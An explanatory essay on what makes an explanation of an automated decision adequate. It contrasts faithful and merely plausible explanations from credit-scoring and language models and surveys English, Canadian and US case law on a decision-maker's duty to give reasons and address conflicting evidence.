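# When is a machine's explanation of its decision adequate?

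## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and what is it for?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer program makes or strongly influences. Banks use such programs to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and governments use them on benefit claims and visas. Programmers once wrote the rules by hand. Many of today's programs are learned systems, which means the decision rule comes from fitting the program to data, usually records of past cases, and nobody wrote it down. Learned systems range from a credit-scoring model with a few dozen inputs to a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text and can read a CV and write a paragraph about it.

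Refusing someone a loan or visa is a consequential decision, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects, and the person refused usually wants to know why. The stated reasons for the decision are the account that person receives, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Whether those reasons are adequate is a separate question from whether the decision was right. They are adequate if they serve the purpose for which people require them, and people require them for several purposes.

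### Who or what writes the reasons

In banking and insurance, the reasons given for a decision often come from a second program. A scoring model turns facts about a customer into a number, which determines whether they get a loan or what price they pay. Some scoring models, such as decision trees (chains of if-then questions), are simple enough to read. Others combine their inputs in so many ways that no one can trace a score back through the arithmetic, so the firm runs a separate tool on the model afterwards. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes the main tools. SHAP, a feature attribution method, divides the model's output among the inputs and gives each a number. LIME alters the customer's details slightly, reruns the model, and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual tool searches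 for the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

A motorist might read that her premium is based 40% on her driving history, 30% on her type of car and 20% on where she lives. A house buyer might read that the bank would have approved his mortgage if his average debt had been 15% lower. Both explanations come from a tool that is separate from the model and probes it from outside. The tool can describe the model incorrectly even when the model's assessment of the customer is correct.

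A language model can write both a decision and a reason for it, without a second program to produce the explanation. Some hiring software already works roughly this way. Talenteria, a recruitment platform that uses OpenAI's models to screen candidates, gives each applicant a score out of ten and a short written summary. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reproduces one such summary, from a trial in early 2026, for an applicant to a legal post. According to the summary, the applicant had under three years of relevant experience, short of a seven-year threshold, and lacked depth in human rights work. The score was 7 out of 10. Talenteria says employers remain responsible for the decision and should not rely on the score alone, but a recruiter who simply follows the score lets the model decide.

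A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it made a decision. The same process produces the explanation and the decision, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this process gives the model no information about its own workings. They add that asking for an explanation may change the answer.

In other cases, a person decides and the machine helps with the writing. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, judges in Britain's immigration tribunals are officially allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to prepare for hearings and write decisions. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment. The courts service says the tool is mainly for transcribing what judges dictate. Here the judge's own thinking causes the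 decision, and the drafted text can match that thinking only as far as the judge supplies it or checks that it is there.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported in October 2026 that the Home Office uses generative AI to summarise claimants' files and to search policy in every asylum decision. These tools don't write the reasons for a decision, but they shape what the official reads before making it.

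### Causes, grounds and descriptions of the system

Suppose Ruth applies for a loan to replace her van. The bank's scoring model puts her below the cut-off, and she asks why. A clerk might tell her, "Your postcode brought your score down." The clerk might instead say, "We don't lend to people who already owe more than half their yearly income, because too many of them default," or "Our system takes items from your credit file and turns them into a score out of a thousand." People call each of these an explanation, but they answer different questions.

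The remark about her postcode gives a cause of the output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) uses "explanation" in this causal sense and says that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the output.

The remark about debt gives grounds for the refusal, meaning considerations that would make it a good decision whether or not they played any part in it. Writers disagree about how far a justification can depart from the actual causes of a decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on legal writing, treats an explanation of the main factors as one part of a justification, so a justification without a true causal account would be incomplete. On the first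 definition, the bank can justify refusing Ruth by citing her debts even if the model did not use them.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) nevertheless makes a serious argument for preferring grounds. It draws on an old philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. Nobody expects a judge to provide a record of their neurons firing or of how their mind wandered during the hearing. Górski considers a printout of a credit model's weights much the same sort of thing, and thinks the customer needs facts, rules and a chain of argument instead. That seems right about the printout. But if the model's decision depends on something other than the argument Ruth is given, she gains little from being able to dispute that argument, because she could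 refute it without changing what caused her refusal.

The remark about the score out of a thousand describes the system. It is true of every applicant, and the bank could have printed it before Ruth applied. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that before a decision a firm can describe only how its system works in general, while afterwards it can also give the weights and circumstances of the particular case. They make an exception for simple models that the firm discloses in full, since an applicant could then work out her own result beforehand. For more complex models, the general account can be misleading about an individual case. Górski gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income overall, although credit history may have decided the result for one particular customer.

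Descriptions of the system do help people judge whether anyone should be using it. The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) asks organisations to show that they followed good practice in design and deployment, and to make clear the reasoning behind the individual outcome. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve the word "justification" for the wider case for using a model on a whole population. They leave the judgment of the model's reliability mostly to experts, who look at its track record rather than at any one refusal.

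### A convincing letter and a true one

Suppose the model lowered Ruth's score for two reasons, her postcode and the fact that she moved in eight months ago. If either had been different, she would have passed. Her debts did not affect her score.

The bank writes to Ruth that her debts are too high for her income. This explanation is plausible, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as convincing to humans, and any loan officer would accept it. But it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match the factors that actually produced the decision. Her score would stay the same even if she cleared her debts.

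Suppose the bank instead writes that it refused Ruth because of her postcode and her recent move. The letter is faithful, but the refusal may still be indefensible, since a postcode is better evidence of how Ruth's neighbours repay their loans than of how she does. Similarly, if the bank had given the model someone else's missed payments, a letter citing those payments would be a faithful account of a wrong decision.

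The convincing but unfaithful letter is the more dangerous of the two, because the postcode letter at least gives Ruth something to object to. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that such explanations can hide a model's reliance on accidental correlations or on evidence that does not support its answer. Language models may be especially prone to producing them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models makes their self-explanations plausible by default, with no comparable pressure towards faithfulness. Careful reading cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. That requires testing it against the model's behaviour, and the tests are all indirect because nobody can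 observe the decision process directly.

Faithfulness has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness requires that every factor in the explanation influenced the decision, and completeness requires that the explanation include every factor that did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) cites earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues, which describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

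Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, state the idea with sets. Let C be the set of separate facts in the input, and let K be those the explanation credits. The explanation is sound if every fact in K has a causal effect on the answer, and complete if no fact in C but outside K has one. A fact outside K that does affect the answer is a hidden influence.

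For Ruth, C might contain five facts: income, debts, missed payments, postcode and time at her address. A letter that mentions only her recent move is sound but incomplete, because it omits the postcode, which also influenced the decision. A letter that lists all five facts is complete but unsound, because her debts had no effect on the decision. A firm can easily achieve completeness this way if nobody also asks for soundness. The letter about her debts is neither sound nor complete. A weakness of the definition is that it is all-or-nothing. A fact that takes one point off her score counts the same as one that takes off a hundred, and Ruth would surely want to know which was which.

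*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a technical paper, uses "completeness" in another sense, to mean how far an explanation applies to other cases. One can measure this as the share of all cases that the explanation fits. An account of Ruth's refusal could leave nothing out and still be incomplete in this sense, because it fits no one else's case.

### What the reasons are for

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives three purposes for explaining an automated decision: to help people understand it, contest it, and change their behaviour to get a better result next time. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) named largely the same purposes and added two: catching errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and holding the people in charge accountable.

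An explanation needs the least detail when its purpose is understanding. Someone who wants to know roughly what happened can make do with the main one or two factors, and a full list may get in the way. Some participants wanted reasons simply because they generally like having them. One reason participants gave for not needing an explanation was that they might not understand it.

Someone other than the person affected, such as an auditor or a supervisor, often does the checking. A checker wants to know whether the data were right, or why two similar-looking applicants got different answers. Gaps in an explanation matter a great deal to checkers because the fault may lie in what was left out. Checkers can also use more technical detail than customers can. Accordingly, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see accounts of a model's overall behaviour as mainly for developers, validators and regulators,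 and accounts of single outputs as mainly for customers.

A person who challenges a decision wants to undo one that has already been made. Huang and Grote say she needs information she can use as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke it. In their view, the information must show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It need not be an explanation; a figure for how uncertain the model was about her might do. The relationship is adversarial, because she suspects a mistake and the institution may prefer that she not find it.

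An explanation can help people change their future situation by showing them recourse, which is a change they could make that would alter the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got them an interview. Such advice assumes that nothing was wrong with the original decision. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that it also gives the institution power over how people live, even as it helps them get what they want. She imagines a child-protection system that lists what parents must do to keep their child, from tidying the house to moving home. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question the list.

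Huang and Grote's most useful point is that challenge and recourse also require different facts. A challenge usually rests on a factor that should not have counted, such as race, sex or age, and people mostly cannot change such factors. Recourse is useful only if it concerns things the person can change, so no single counterfactual will serve both purposes. On Huang and Grote's view, the improper factor need not be the main reason for a refusal, as long as the outcome would have been different without it.

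Disciplining the decider is the only purpose that reasons can still serve if Ruth throws the letter away. Giving a reason typically means stating a rule broader than the decision itself, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed in a passage that *The Case Against Explainability* quotes. A bank that tells Ruth it refused her because she moved recently implies that it will treat other recent movers the same way, and its critics can hold it to that. Pamuk wants this discipline to apply to the whole system, with public reasons for how it distributes benefits and burdens. Either way, the discipline depends on the reasons being faithful to the system. If the rule in the letter is not the rule the model uses, the bank can break the stated rule with the next applicant without noticing.

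An unfaithful explanation might still help someone who has yet to make a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also propose that people who are still deciding should treat a model's reasons as arguments and weigh them on their merits. These positions are compatible only while the decision is open. A doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the evidence from the patient, even if that argument isn't how the model reached the diagnosis. Ruth, however, has already been refused and needs to know what produced the refusal.

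Whether an explanation is adequate always depends on which of these purposes it has to serve. The letter that mentions only Ruth's recent move is sound, and it is adequate if she wants to know whether waiting would help. But it is useless if she wants to contest the use of her postcode, and she can't tell that from the letter. For human decision-makers, the law largely determines which of these purposes their reasons must serve.

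## What must a person's reasons for a decision contain?

Lord Carnwath wrote in the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) that English public authorities have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, although legislation requires many of them to do so and fairness sometimes does too. As an example of fairness requiring reasons, he cited an earlier case about prisoners serving life for murder, whose minimum terms the Home Secretary used to set. The judges in that case held that such a prisoner should have the Home Secretary's reasons, because a prisoner who knew only his crime and the number of years had almost no way of finding out whether the decision had gone wrong. Professional judges, unlike officials, have a general duty to give reasons.

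Where there is a duty to give reasons, English, Canadian and American courts overlap a good deal on what satisfies it. None of their standards is very exact, because judges keep adding that what is required depends on the case.

### The issues that mattered

When English courts judge whether the reasons for a decision are adequate, they usually start from *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), a House of Lords case about a mobile home. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived without planning permission since 1985 on land she owned in the green belt, where planning policy forbids most building. A planning inspector let her stay because she was a Gypsy, had no other site to go to, and was seriously ill. Together, he thought, these facts made up the "very special circumstances" that the policy required. The Court of Appeal quashed his decision and asked for a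 much fuller analysis. Lord Brown restored it, writing that not everyone would have decided the same way, "but there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

Lord Brown also summarised the law in a paragraph that courts have quoted ever since. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. A reader must be able to see why the decision-maker decided as they did, what they concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", and how they resolved any issue of law or fact. The reasons must not leave substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy. They should also let a disappointed developer judge the chances of getting permission for something else, and let opponents of a successful developer see what the decision means for later applications. So reasons must help people challenge a decision or seek a different outcome, and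 give outsiders a policy they can hold the authority to in later cases.

In the Dover case, the council's planning committee approved 521 homes in a protected landscape, although its own officers had advised cutting the number to 365. The permission ran to more than 50 pages and listed 183 conditions, but it did not state the reasons for granting it. The developer's lawyers argued that elected councillors need meet only a lighter standard than an inspector. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and held that the permission could not stand. A committee that follows its officers' report may not need to add anything, and one that departs from it normally needs to explain only the points of difference. In either case, the test is whether the explanation leaves room for "genuine doubt" about what the authority decided and why.

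A judge must identify the issues that were vital to the conclusion and explain how he or she resolved them, but need not identify every factor that weighed in assessing the evidence. The Court of Appeal held this in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), where it wanted to stop a stream of appeals about inadequate reasons that an earlier ruling had set off. The barrister Simon Hill describes the case as still the leading authority in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* (2026).

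This rule requires much less than completeness, since a judge may leave out many influences as long as she deals with the issues that decided the case. But she must do more than list factors. A claimant who reads "I considered the claimant's age, her records and the medical report" learns of three possible influences on the decision, but not why she lost.

Disciplinary tribunals work to a version of the same rule. In *Shabir v General Medical Council* (2023), an appeal by a doctor, a High Court judge boiled the cases down to seven points, which Hill sets out in full. In substance they are:

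1. Reasons exist so that the losing party knows why they lost and can consider an appeal.
2. A tribunal has done enough if its reasons are apparent, either because it spelled them out or because a reader can readily infer them from the decision as a whole.
3. It need not deal with every argument.
4. In a straightforward case it can generally set out the alleged facts and say whether it finds them proved.
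5. In an exceptional case, a few sentences on the salient issues may be essential.
6. Even in a case that is not straightforward, it need not always give specific reasons for disbelieving the practitioner.
7. If the reasons are unclear, the appeal court should look at the underlying material for reasons that justify the decision. It should allow the appeal only if it still cannot understand why the tribunal decided as it did.

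The seventh point is lenient towards tribunals and hard to reconcile with the idea that reasons should tell the loser why they lost. A doctor who needs an appeal court to reconstruct the reasons did not have them when he was deciding whether to appeal. The judges in *English* recognised this difficulty and said that a judge has not done his duty if his reasons become clear only once the appeal is over.

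### Answering the person affected

Canadian courts put more weight on whether the decision-maker listened to the parties, and they treat reasons as evidence of that as well as an explanation of the result. In the leading case, *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada said that reasons must meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns that the parties raise. Officials need not respond to every argument, because having to do so would paralyse them. But if an official fails to "meaningfully grapple with key issues", a court may doubt whether the official was alert to the matter.

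The Supreme Court of Canada also concluded that, where reasons are necessary, an official must use them to justify the decision to the people it affects. It is not enough that the decision could be justified. The Court cited an airline case from the year before, in which it had set a decision aside for its reasoning even though the outcome may have been reasonable. An official who departs from a long-standing practice must also explain the departure. According to another passage of the judgment, reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, reasons often fail because they repeat the words of the statute, summarise the arguments and then announce a conclusion. A court must be able to follow the analysis from the evidence to the result.

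Canada's tax agency failed in roughly this way in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Jennings-Clyde, Inc. v. Attorney General of Canada* (2025). A company had asked to file its returns late so that it could claim refunds, with six-figure sums at stake, and the agency refused. The agency said that an earlier court ruling in a taxpayer's favour was distinguishable and that Parliament had "made it clear" that the deadline could not move, but it did not explain how the ruling differed or where Parliament had made this clear. It also said the company had raised the earlier ruling, though as far as the judges could tell from the file, the agency had raised it itself. The court sent the matter back for a fresh decision.

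Justice Stratas used the case to explain why courts insist on explanations. He said that officials owe them in return for holding power over other people's lives, and he gave three practical benefits. Officials who write down their reasons often discover gaps in their thinking, or find that they need to hear more from the parties. The person affected learns that the official considered their main arguments and why the official rejected them. The public, the courts and others under the same regulator can hold the official to account.

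English and Canadian courts differ on whether more important decisions require a higher standard of reasoning. The House of Lords followed an earlier ruling that the standard does not rise with the importance of the decision, at least in planning matters. Lord Brown suspected that the Court of Appeal had asked for too much in Mrs Porter's case because it cared so much about the green belt. The Supreme Court of Canada says that reasons must reflect the stakes when a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood. The two approaches may differ less in practice, because English judges let the amount of detail depend on the issues, and a decision that could ruin someone usually raises more of them.

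### Grounds given at the time

American law similarly requires government agencies to explain their reasoning. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed a road-safety agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had learned that carmakers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, so it no longer expected the rule to save many lives. The justices pointed out that it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. They held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it.

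In court, lawyers defending the agency's decision offered reasons for not requiring airbags, but the justices refused to consider them because the agency had not given those reasons when it acted. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission would not let them profit from those shares, saying that the courts' own rules on the duties of company managers forbade it. The Supreme Court read the precedents differently, and it would not uphold the order on a better ground that the Commission had not used when it acted.

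The rule is narrow. It did not stop the Commission from reconsidering and making the same order again, this time relying on its own experience and on the statute it administered. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947, four years after ruling for the managers. The rule exists partly because Congress gave this choice to the Commission, and a court that supplied the missing ground would be making the choice itself. That concern does not arise between courts, and the justices noted in 1943 that an appeal court can uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

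English and Canadian courts are also wary of reasons given after a decision, and say so more openly. Hill quotes a 2026 case in which someone proposed asking a magistrates' court to supplement its inadequate reasons. The judge refused, citing the risk that a decision-maker will "consciously or unconsciously" shore up the original decision. Later reasons may clarify the earlier ones, but in general they may not contradict or replace them. In 2026, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal considered a permit for a radioactive waste site in the habitat of protected species. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to 'Reasons First'* (2026), the judges searched the minister's letter, the permit and an internal memorandum, and found nothing on how the minister had interpreted the key condition in the statute. They would not rely on a civil servant's later sworn statement. They could guess why the site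 might have been a defensible choice, but said it was not their job to write the minister's reasons.

There is an exception for judges, which depends on what the judge was thinking at the time. English courts encourage a losing party's lawyer to point out gaps so that the judge can fill them. In a 2025 ruling that Hill also quotes, the Court of Appeal said that a judge may add a postscript containing reasoning that the judge had in mind but left out by mistake. A justification that the judge thought of afterwards is not acceptable. The distinction is sensible, but usually only the judge knows whether the reasoning in a postscript came before or after the decision.

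### What the decision-maker may leave out

These duties are lighter in practice than they sound. Lord Brown said he would be glad if his summary discouraged challenges.

Decision-makers need not mention minor points, and courts won't readily infer from silence that they forgot them. The council in Mrs Porter's case complained that the inspector had not weighed her unlawful occupation of the site. The House of Lords held that this was not a main issue in dispute. The inspector had recorded the site's history and knew that she was seeking retrospective permission, so there was no basis for thinking he had overlooked the point.

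Reasons may also be short. Justice Stratas accepted that an agency dealing with millions of taxpayers cannot write like an appeal court, and said that judges will infer its reasoning if the decision gives them enough to do so. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, officials can refer to public documents and reuse a good plain-language explanation of a recurring issue. Reusing an explanation is efficient and helps officials treat like cases alike. But because the explanation was written before the official opened the file, it can't by itself show that anyone thought about that particular taxpayer.

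Short reasons are easier to defend when their readers already know the argument. Planning inspectors write for parties who have usually sat through a hearing or exchanged long written submissions, and the House of Lords quoted an earlier judge's remark that an inspector "is not writing an examination paper". Someone who filled in a form and received a refusal in the post has heard no argument, so a letter that would be adequate for Mrs Porter's council might be useless to them. English courts have said less about such readers.

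Two English cases show how far a court can go in inferring reasons that the decision-maker did not state. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government v Proudfoot Properties Ltd* (2013), a landowner who wanted to build six houses said the council had promised him a change of use if he stopped keeping pigs. The inspector refused permission, noting that the council disagreed but not saying whom he believed. The judges thought his reasoning clear enough. He had found that only a refusal could protect the landscape and road safety, so he must have meant that even a genuine promise would not justify granting permission.

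In *Shah Ali v The General Medical Council* (2024), the High Court considered a tribunal's finding that a doctor had been dishonest when he denied on a form that he was under investigation. The doctor claimed that a recruiter had told him by telephone that such investigations were irrelevant, which she denied. The tribunal recorded both accounts in a 90-page determination but never chose between them. The judge thought the tribunal would probably have believed the recruiter, but he would not make that finding on its behalf. He said it was not his task to formulate reasons that would have justified the finding of dishonesty but "were not the reasons of the Tribunal", and he set the finding aside. This limits the seventh point in *Shabir*, since a court that searches the file for reasons to justify a decision can use only those the tribunal actually held.

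Finally, the planning statute that governed Mrs Porter's case lets a court quash a decision for poor reasons only if the person complaining proves that the reasons substantially prejudiced them. This can happen, for example, if the reasons are so obscure that the person can't tell whether the decision was lawful, or what else they might successfully apply for. The Supreme Court of Canada is stricter with officials. It says that where the law requires reasons and an official gives none, a court will generally set the decision aside and send it back.

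### Whether the reasons must be the real ones

English judges describe the duty to give reasons in causal language. Lord Brown looked for what had moved the inspector. In Dr Ali's case, the High Court said that an appeal court needs to know the reasons "which caused [the tribunal] to make the decision". If they meant this literally, these judges want faithful reasons, not just plausible ones.

A person who is given reasons for a decision may not be able to check whether they are the real ones. Suppose Ruth gets her van after all and asks the council for a licence to sell coffee from it. The official who handles her application once fell out with her brother, and refuses her because of it. He writes, truthfully, that the street is too narrow and already has two coffee vans. Ruth had argued that the street was wide enough, and he answers her with a measurement. His letter is clear, deals with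 the main issue and supports the refusal, and Ruth can see from it that a wider street might be worth trying. It would pass Lord Brown's test, and Ruth could win only if she found out about the quarrel.

Courts don't usually investigate whether the reasons given for a decision were the real ones. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of the questioning of a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and compared it to questioning a judge about a judgment. When a group decides, there may not be one set of real reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada gives the example of a lawyers' society that decides by a vote. The UK Supreme Court accepted that councillors who follow their officers' recommendation can be taken to share the officers' reasoning. This is a convenient assumption, since nobody knows what each councillor had in mind when voting.

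Judges have one good argument that written reasons are evidence of what caused a decision. People who must write out their reasons often find that the reasons don't hold up, and then they change the decision. Henry LJ, in a judgment that Hill quotes, said that the duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind", and Justice Stratas made the same point about officials. If so, requiring good reasons tends to produce decisions that were made for good reasons. But this works only if people's minds are still open when they start to write. Ruth's official had already made up his mind, so writing the reasons was only a drafting exercise for him.

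Courts look behind the stated reasons when something outside them gives cause for doubt. They distrust an affidavit sworn after the challenge has begun, and they doubt reasons that don't match the file, as when the tax agency attributed to the company an argument that the judges could not find in the company's submissions. Bias is also cause for doubt. The Supreme Court of Canada pointed to an immigration case in which the official had relied on irrelevant stereotypes, and added that even a reasonable outcome cannot stand if the decision-maker reached it on an improper basis.

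The clearest example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A majority of the justices thought the evidence before him could support the choice, but a different majority refused to let the decision stand on that explanation. Documents and testimony showed that he had set out to add the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had then looked for a department willing to request it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the voting-rights reason seemed to be contrived. The challengers had emails and sworn evidence from officials, far more than they would have had from an ordinary official file or a decision letter like the one Ruth has about the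 width of a street.

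## Must the reasons resolve major inconsistencies in the evidence?

Evidence about a person often conflicts. Two doctors may disagree about how long a patient can stand, or an applicant's tax return may not match her bank statements. Many such conflicts don't affect the outcome, so decision-makers can ignore them. A conflict is a major inconsistency if resolving it the other way could change the outcome. Courts in England, the United States and Canada usually expect the reasons to address major inconsistencies, though they allow exceptions and differ on how much the decision-maker has to say.

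### Evidence the judge did not accept

A refuse collector sued Thurrock council after a wheelie bin struck him in the face while he was loading a dustcart. He blamed a fault in the loading mechanism, according to a summary of *Baird v Thurrock Borough Council*. Two women gave evidence for the council about where the bin was after the accident. If they were right, the accident could not have happened as he described. The judge accepted that both women were honest but believed the refuse collector, and did not explain how the women had come to be wrong. Litigation Letter's *Lack of reasons* puts the award at £7,500. In 2005 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

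The refuse collector might well have won again. One sentence of explanation could have been enough, such as that the women had been looking at a different bin. Without it, the council couldn't tell whether the judge had a reason for discounting its best evidence or hadn't noticed that it contradicted his conclusion.

Conflicts between experts usually need a fuller explanation. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the ruling that set off the stream of appeals about inadequate reasons, experts disagreed about whether a property suffered from structural movement. The judge wrote 29 pages, as Hill records, but never explained why he preferred the defendants' experts. The defendants' barrister had offered good reasons in closing, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because it could only guess whether the judge had adopted them.

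Henry LJ used the case to distinguish two kinds of dispute. When two people remember an event differently, a judge can often just say which of them he believes, but when each side has put forward reasoning and analysis, he must engage with it and explain why he prefers one side's case. The Court of Appeal later added, in *English*, that a judge need not pretend to know as much as the experts. He might say that one expert's account fitted the other facts better, or that one expert was better qualified or plainly more objective.

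The fullest English statement is in the Court of Appeal's *Simetra Global Assets Ltd & Anor v Ikon Finance Ltd & Ors* (2019). Two investment companies said a currency trader had defrauded them. Ikon, which owned the trading platform, had signed letters confirming that accounts in the companies' names held about $292 million, but the money was not there. Ikon replied that the letters referred to demonstration accounts, which are for practising trading with notional money. After a 13-day trial, the judge accepted this and cleared Ikon of dishonesty in a 13-page judgment.

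The judge said almost nothing about the documents from the time. They showed that the demonstration accounts had appeared on Ikon's platform the day before the first letter, with balances specified to the cent and close to those in the companies' latest statements. They also showed that the companies had spent months pressing for confirmation that their money was real. There may have been an innocent explanation, but the judge did not give one.

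Males LJ drew four points from the earlier cases. Short judgments are welcome if they are careful. A judge can leave points out but must show that he has considered the evidence as a whole. The best way to do that is to identify the issues, set out the evidence on each, and explain why he accepts or rejects the main items. Fairness also requires a judge to deal with "apparently compelling evidence" against his conclusion and explain why he does not accept it. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial and did not say who should win it.

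A good practical reason to concentrate on the losing evidence is that a judge can write a persuasive account of why the winner should win without opening the loser's documents. In a 2025 case that Hill quotes, Falk LJ advised judges that explaining why the losing party's case fails usually matters more than describing the attractions of the winning one. She thought this fairer and more rigorous.

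### Medical evidence in claims for benefits

The most direct rule is the U.S. Social Security Administration's *SSR 96-8p* (1996), which applies to disability claims. Officials must assess the most that a claimant can still do in an ordinary job, working eight hours a day, five days a week. They must explain how they "considered and resolved" any material inconsistencies or ambiguities in the evidence. If their assessment conflicts with a doctor's opinion, they must also explain why they did not adopt the opinion.

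The 1996 ruling settled some of these conflicts in advance. It required officials to give special weight to the claimant's own doctor, and to treat that doctor's opinion as controlling if tests supported it well and no other substantial evidence contradicted it. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings*, officials handling claims filed since 27 March 2017 no longer defer to any source and must state how persuasive they find each one. They must explain how well the doctor supports the opinion with objective findings and explanation, and how consistent the opinion is with the rest of the evidence. If two differing opinions are equal on both factors, the official must also discuss others, such as how long the doctor has treated the claimant and whether the doctor is a specialist.

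The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Articulation Requirements for Medical Opinions and Prior Administrative Medical Findings* (2017), go a little further than the regulation. The agency tells staff that they should explain the other factors too in most situations, so that claimants and later reviewers can fully understand the analysis.

In *Alexandre Dmitrienko v. The Attorney General of Canada* (2024), a police officer who represented himself won an appeal at Canada's Federal Court of Appeal because of one missing report. He had injured his knee on duty and developed blood clots in his leg and lungs after surgery. Doctors treated the clots successfully, but he still had chest pain, breathlessness and dizziness, and he claimed a pension for these symptoms. Most of the doctors saw no link between the symptoms and the clots. Dr Cameron Stuart, who had examined the question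 for the government's own veterans' department, attributed all of the symptoms to the condition for which Mr Dmitrienko already had a pension.

The appeal panel discussed many of the medical reports but not Dr Stuart's. Mr Dmitrienko pointed this out and asked the panel to reconsider, but the panel left the report out again. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the panel could have rejected Dr Stuart's opinion but first had to "come to grips with it". A lower court had defended the decision by explaining why the report deserved little weight, but the Court of Appeal said that weighing the evidence was the panel's job.

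If an official's reasons never mention a piece of evidence, a Canadian court may infer that the official made a finding without regard to it, and the inference is stronger when the evidence is more important. The principle comes from *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, a 1998 immigration case. Alexi, a company that sells legal research software, quotes it in connection with a visa officer who had ignored an applicant's property holdings. Another passage on Alexi cites the case for the view that it is not enough for an official to make a "blanket statement" of having considered all the evidence.

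### Why the rule has exceptions

Some arguments for requiring less come from the same judgments. In *English*, the Court of Appeal considered what the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg requires under the right to a fair trial. It concluded, in a passage that Hill reproduces, that a court must show that it addressed the essential issues and how it resolved them. It did not think Strasbourg also required a court to explain why it preferred one piece of evidence to another.

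The Strasbourg judges also accept that silence on an argument can sometimes amount to an implied rejection. But in the two Spanish cases that *English* discusses, they could not tell whether Spain's Supreme Court had overlooked an argument or rejected it, or why it might have rejected it, so they found the trials unfair. Implied rejection therefore seems to work only where a reader can see from the rest of the judgment why the argument failed.

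Canadian law presumes that officials considered all the evidence before them, even evidence they did not mention. That is reasonable for a file of hundreds of pages, most of them undisputed. The presumption was not enough to uphold the decision against Mr Dmitrienko, because the unmentioned report concerned the central issue.

The most persuasive argument for requiring less of the reasons is that a judge sometimes has no more to give. A judge who has watched two people give opposite accounts of a conversation may have no reason for believing one of them beyond the impression each made. Henry LJ accepted that in such a case "there may be nothing else to say". If an appeal court insisted on more, the judge would have to invent a reason that had played no part in the decision.

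Males LJ would not say that a judgment is inadequate whenever it fails to meet his requirements, only that its reasoning would then have to be particularly cogent. In an American case that FindLaw reproduces, the judges agreed with the claimant, Liapis, that the official had failed to explain either of the two main factors when dealing with a doctor's opinion, but said that this did not settle the outcome. The regulation also limits what officials must write, because discussing every factor for every opinion would not be feasible in claims with huge files. Officials can deal with all of one doctor's opinions together, and they need not analyse evidence from relatives or employers in the same way.

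These are good arguments for short explanations and for leaving out conflicts that don't matter, but they don't justify saying nothing about credible evidence that would have reversed the result.

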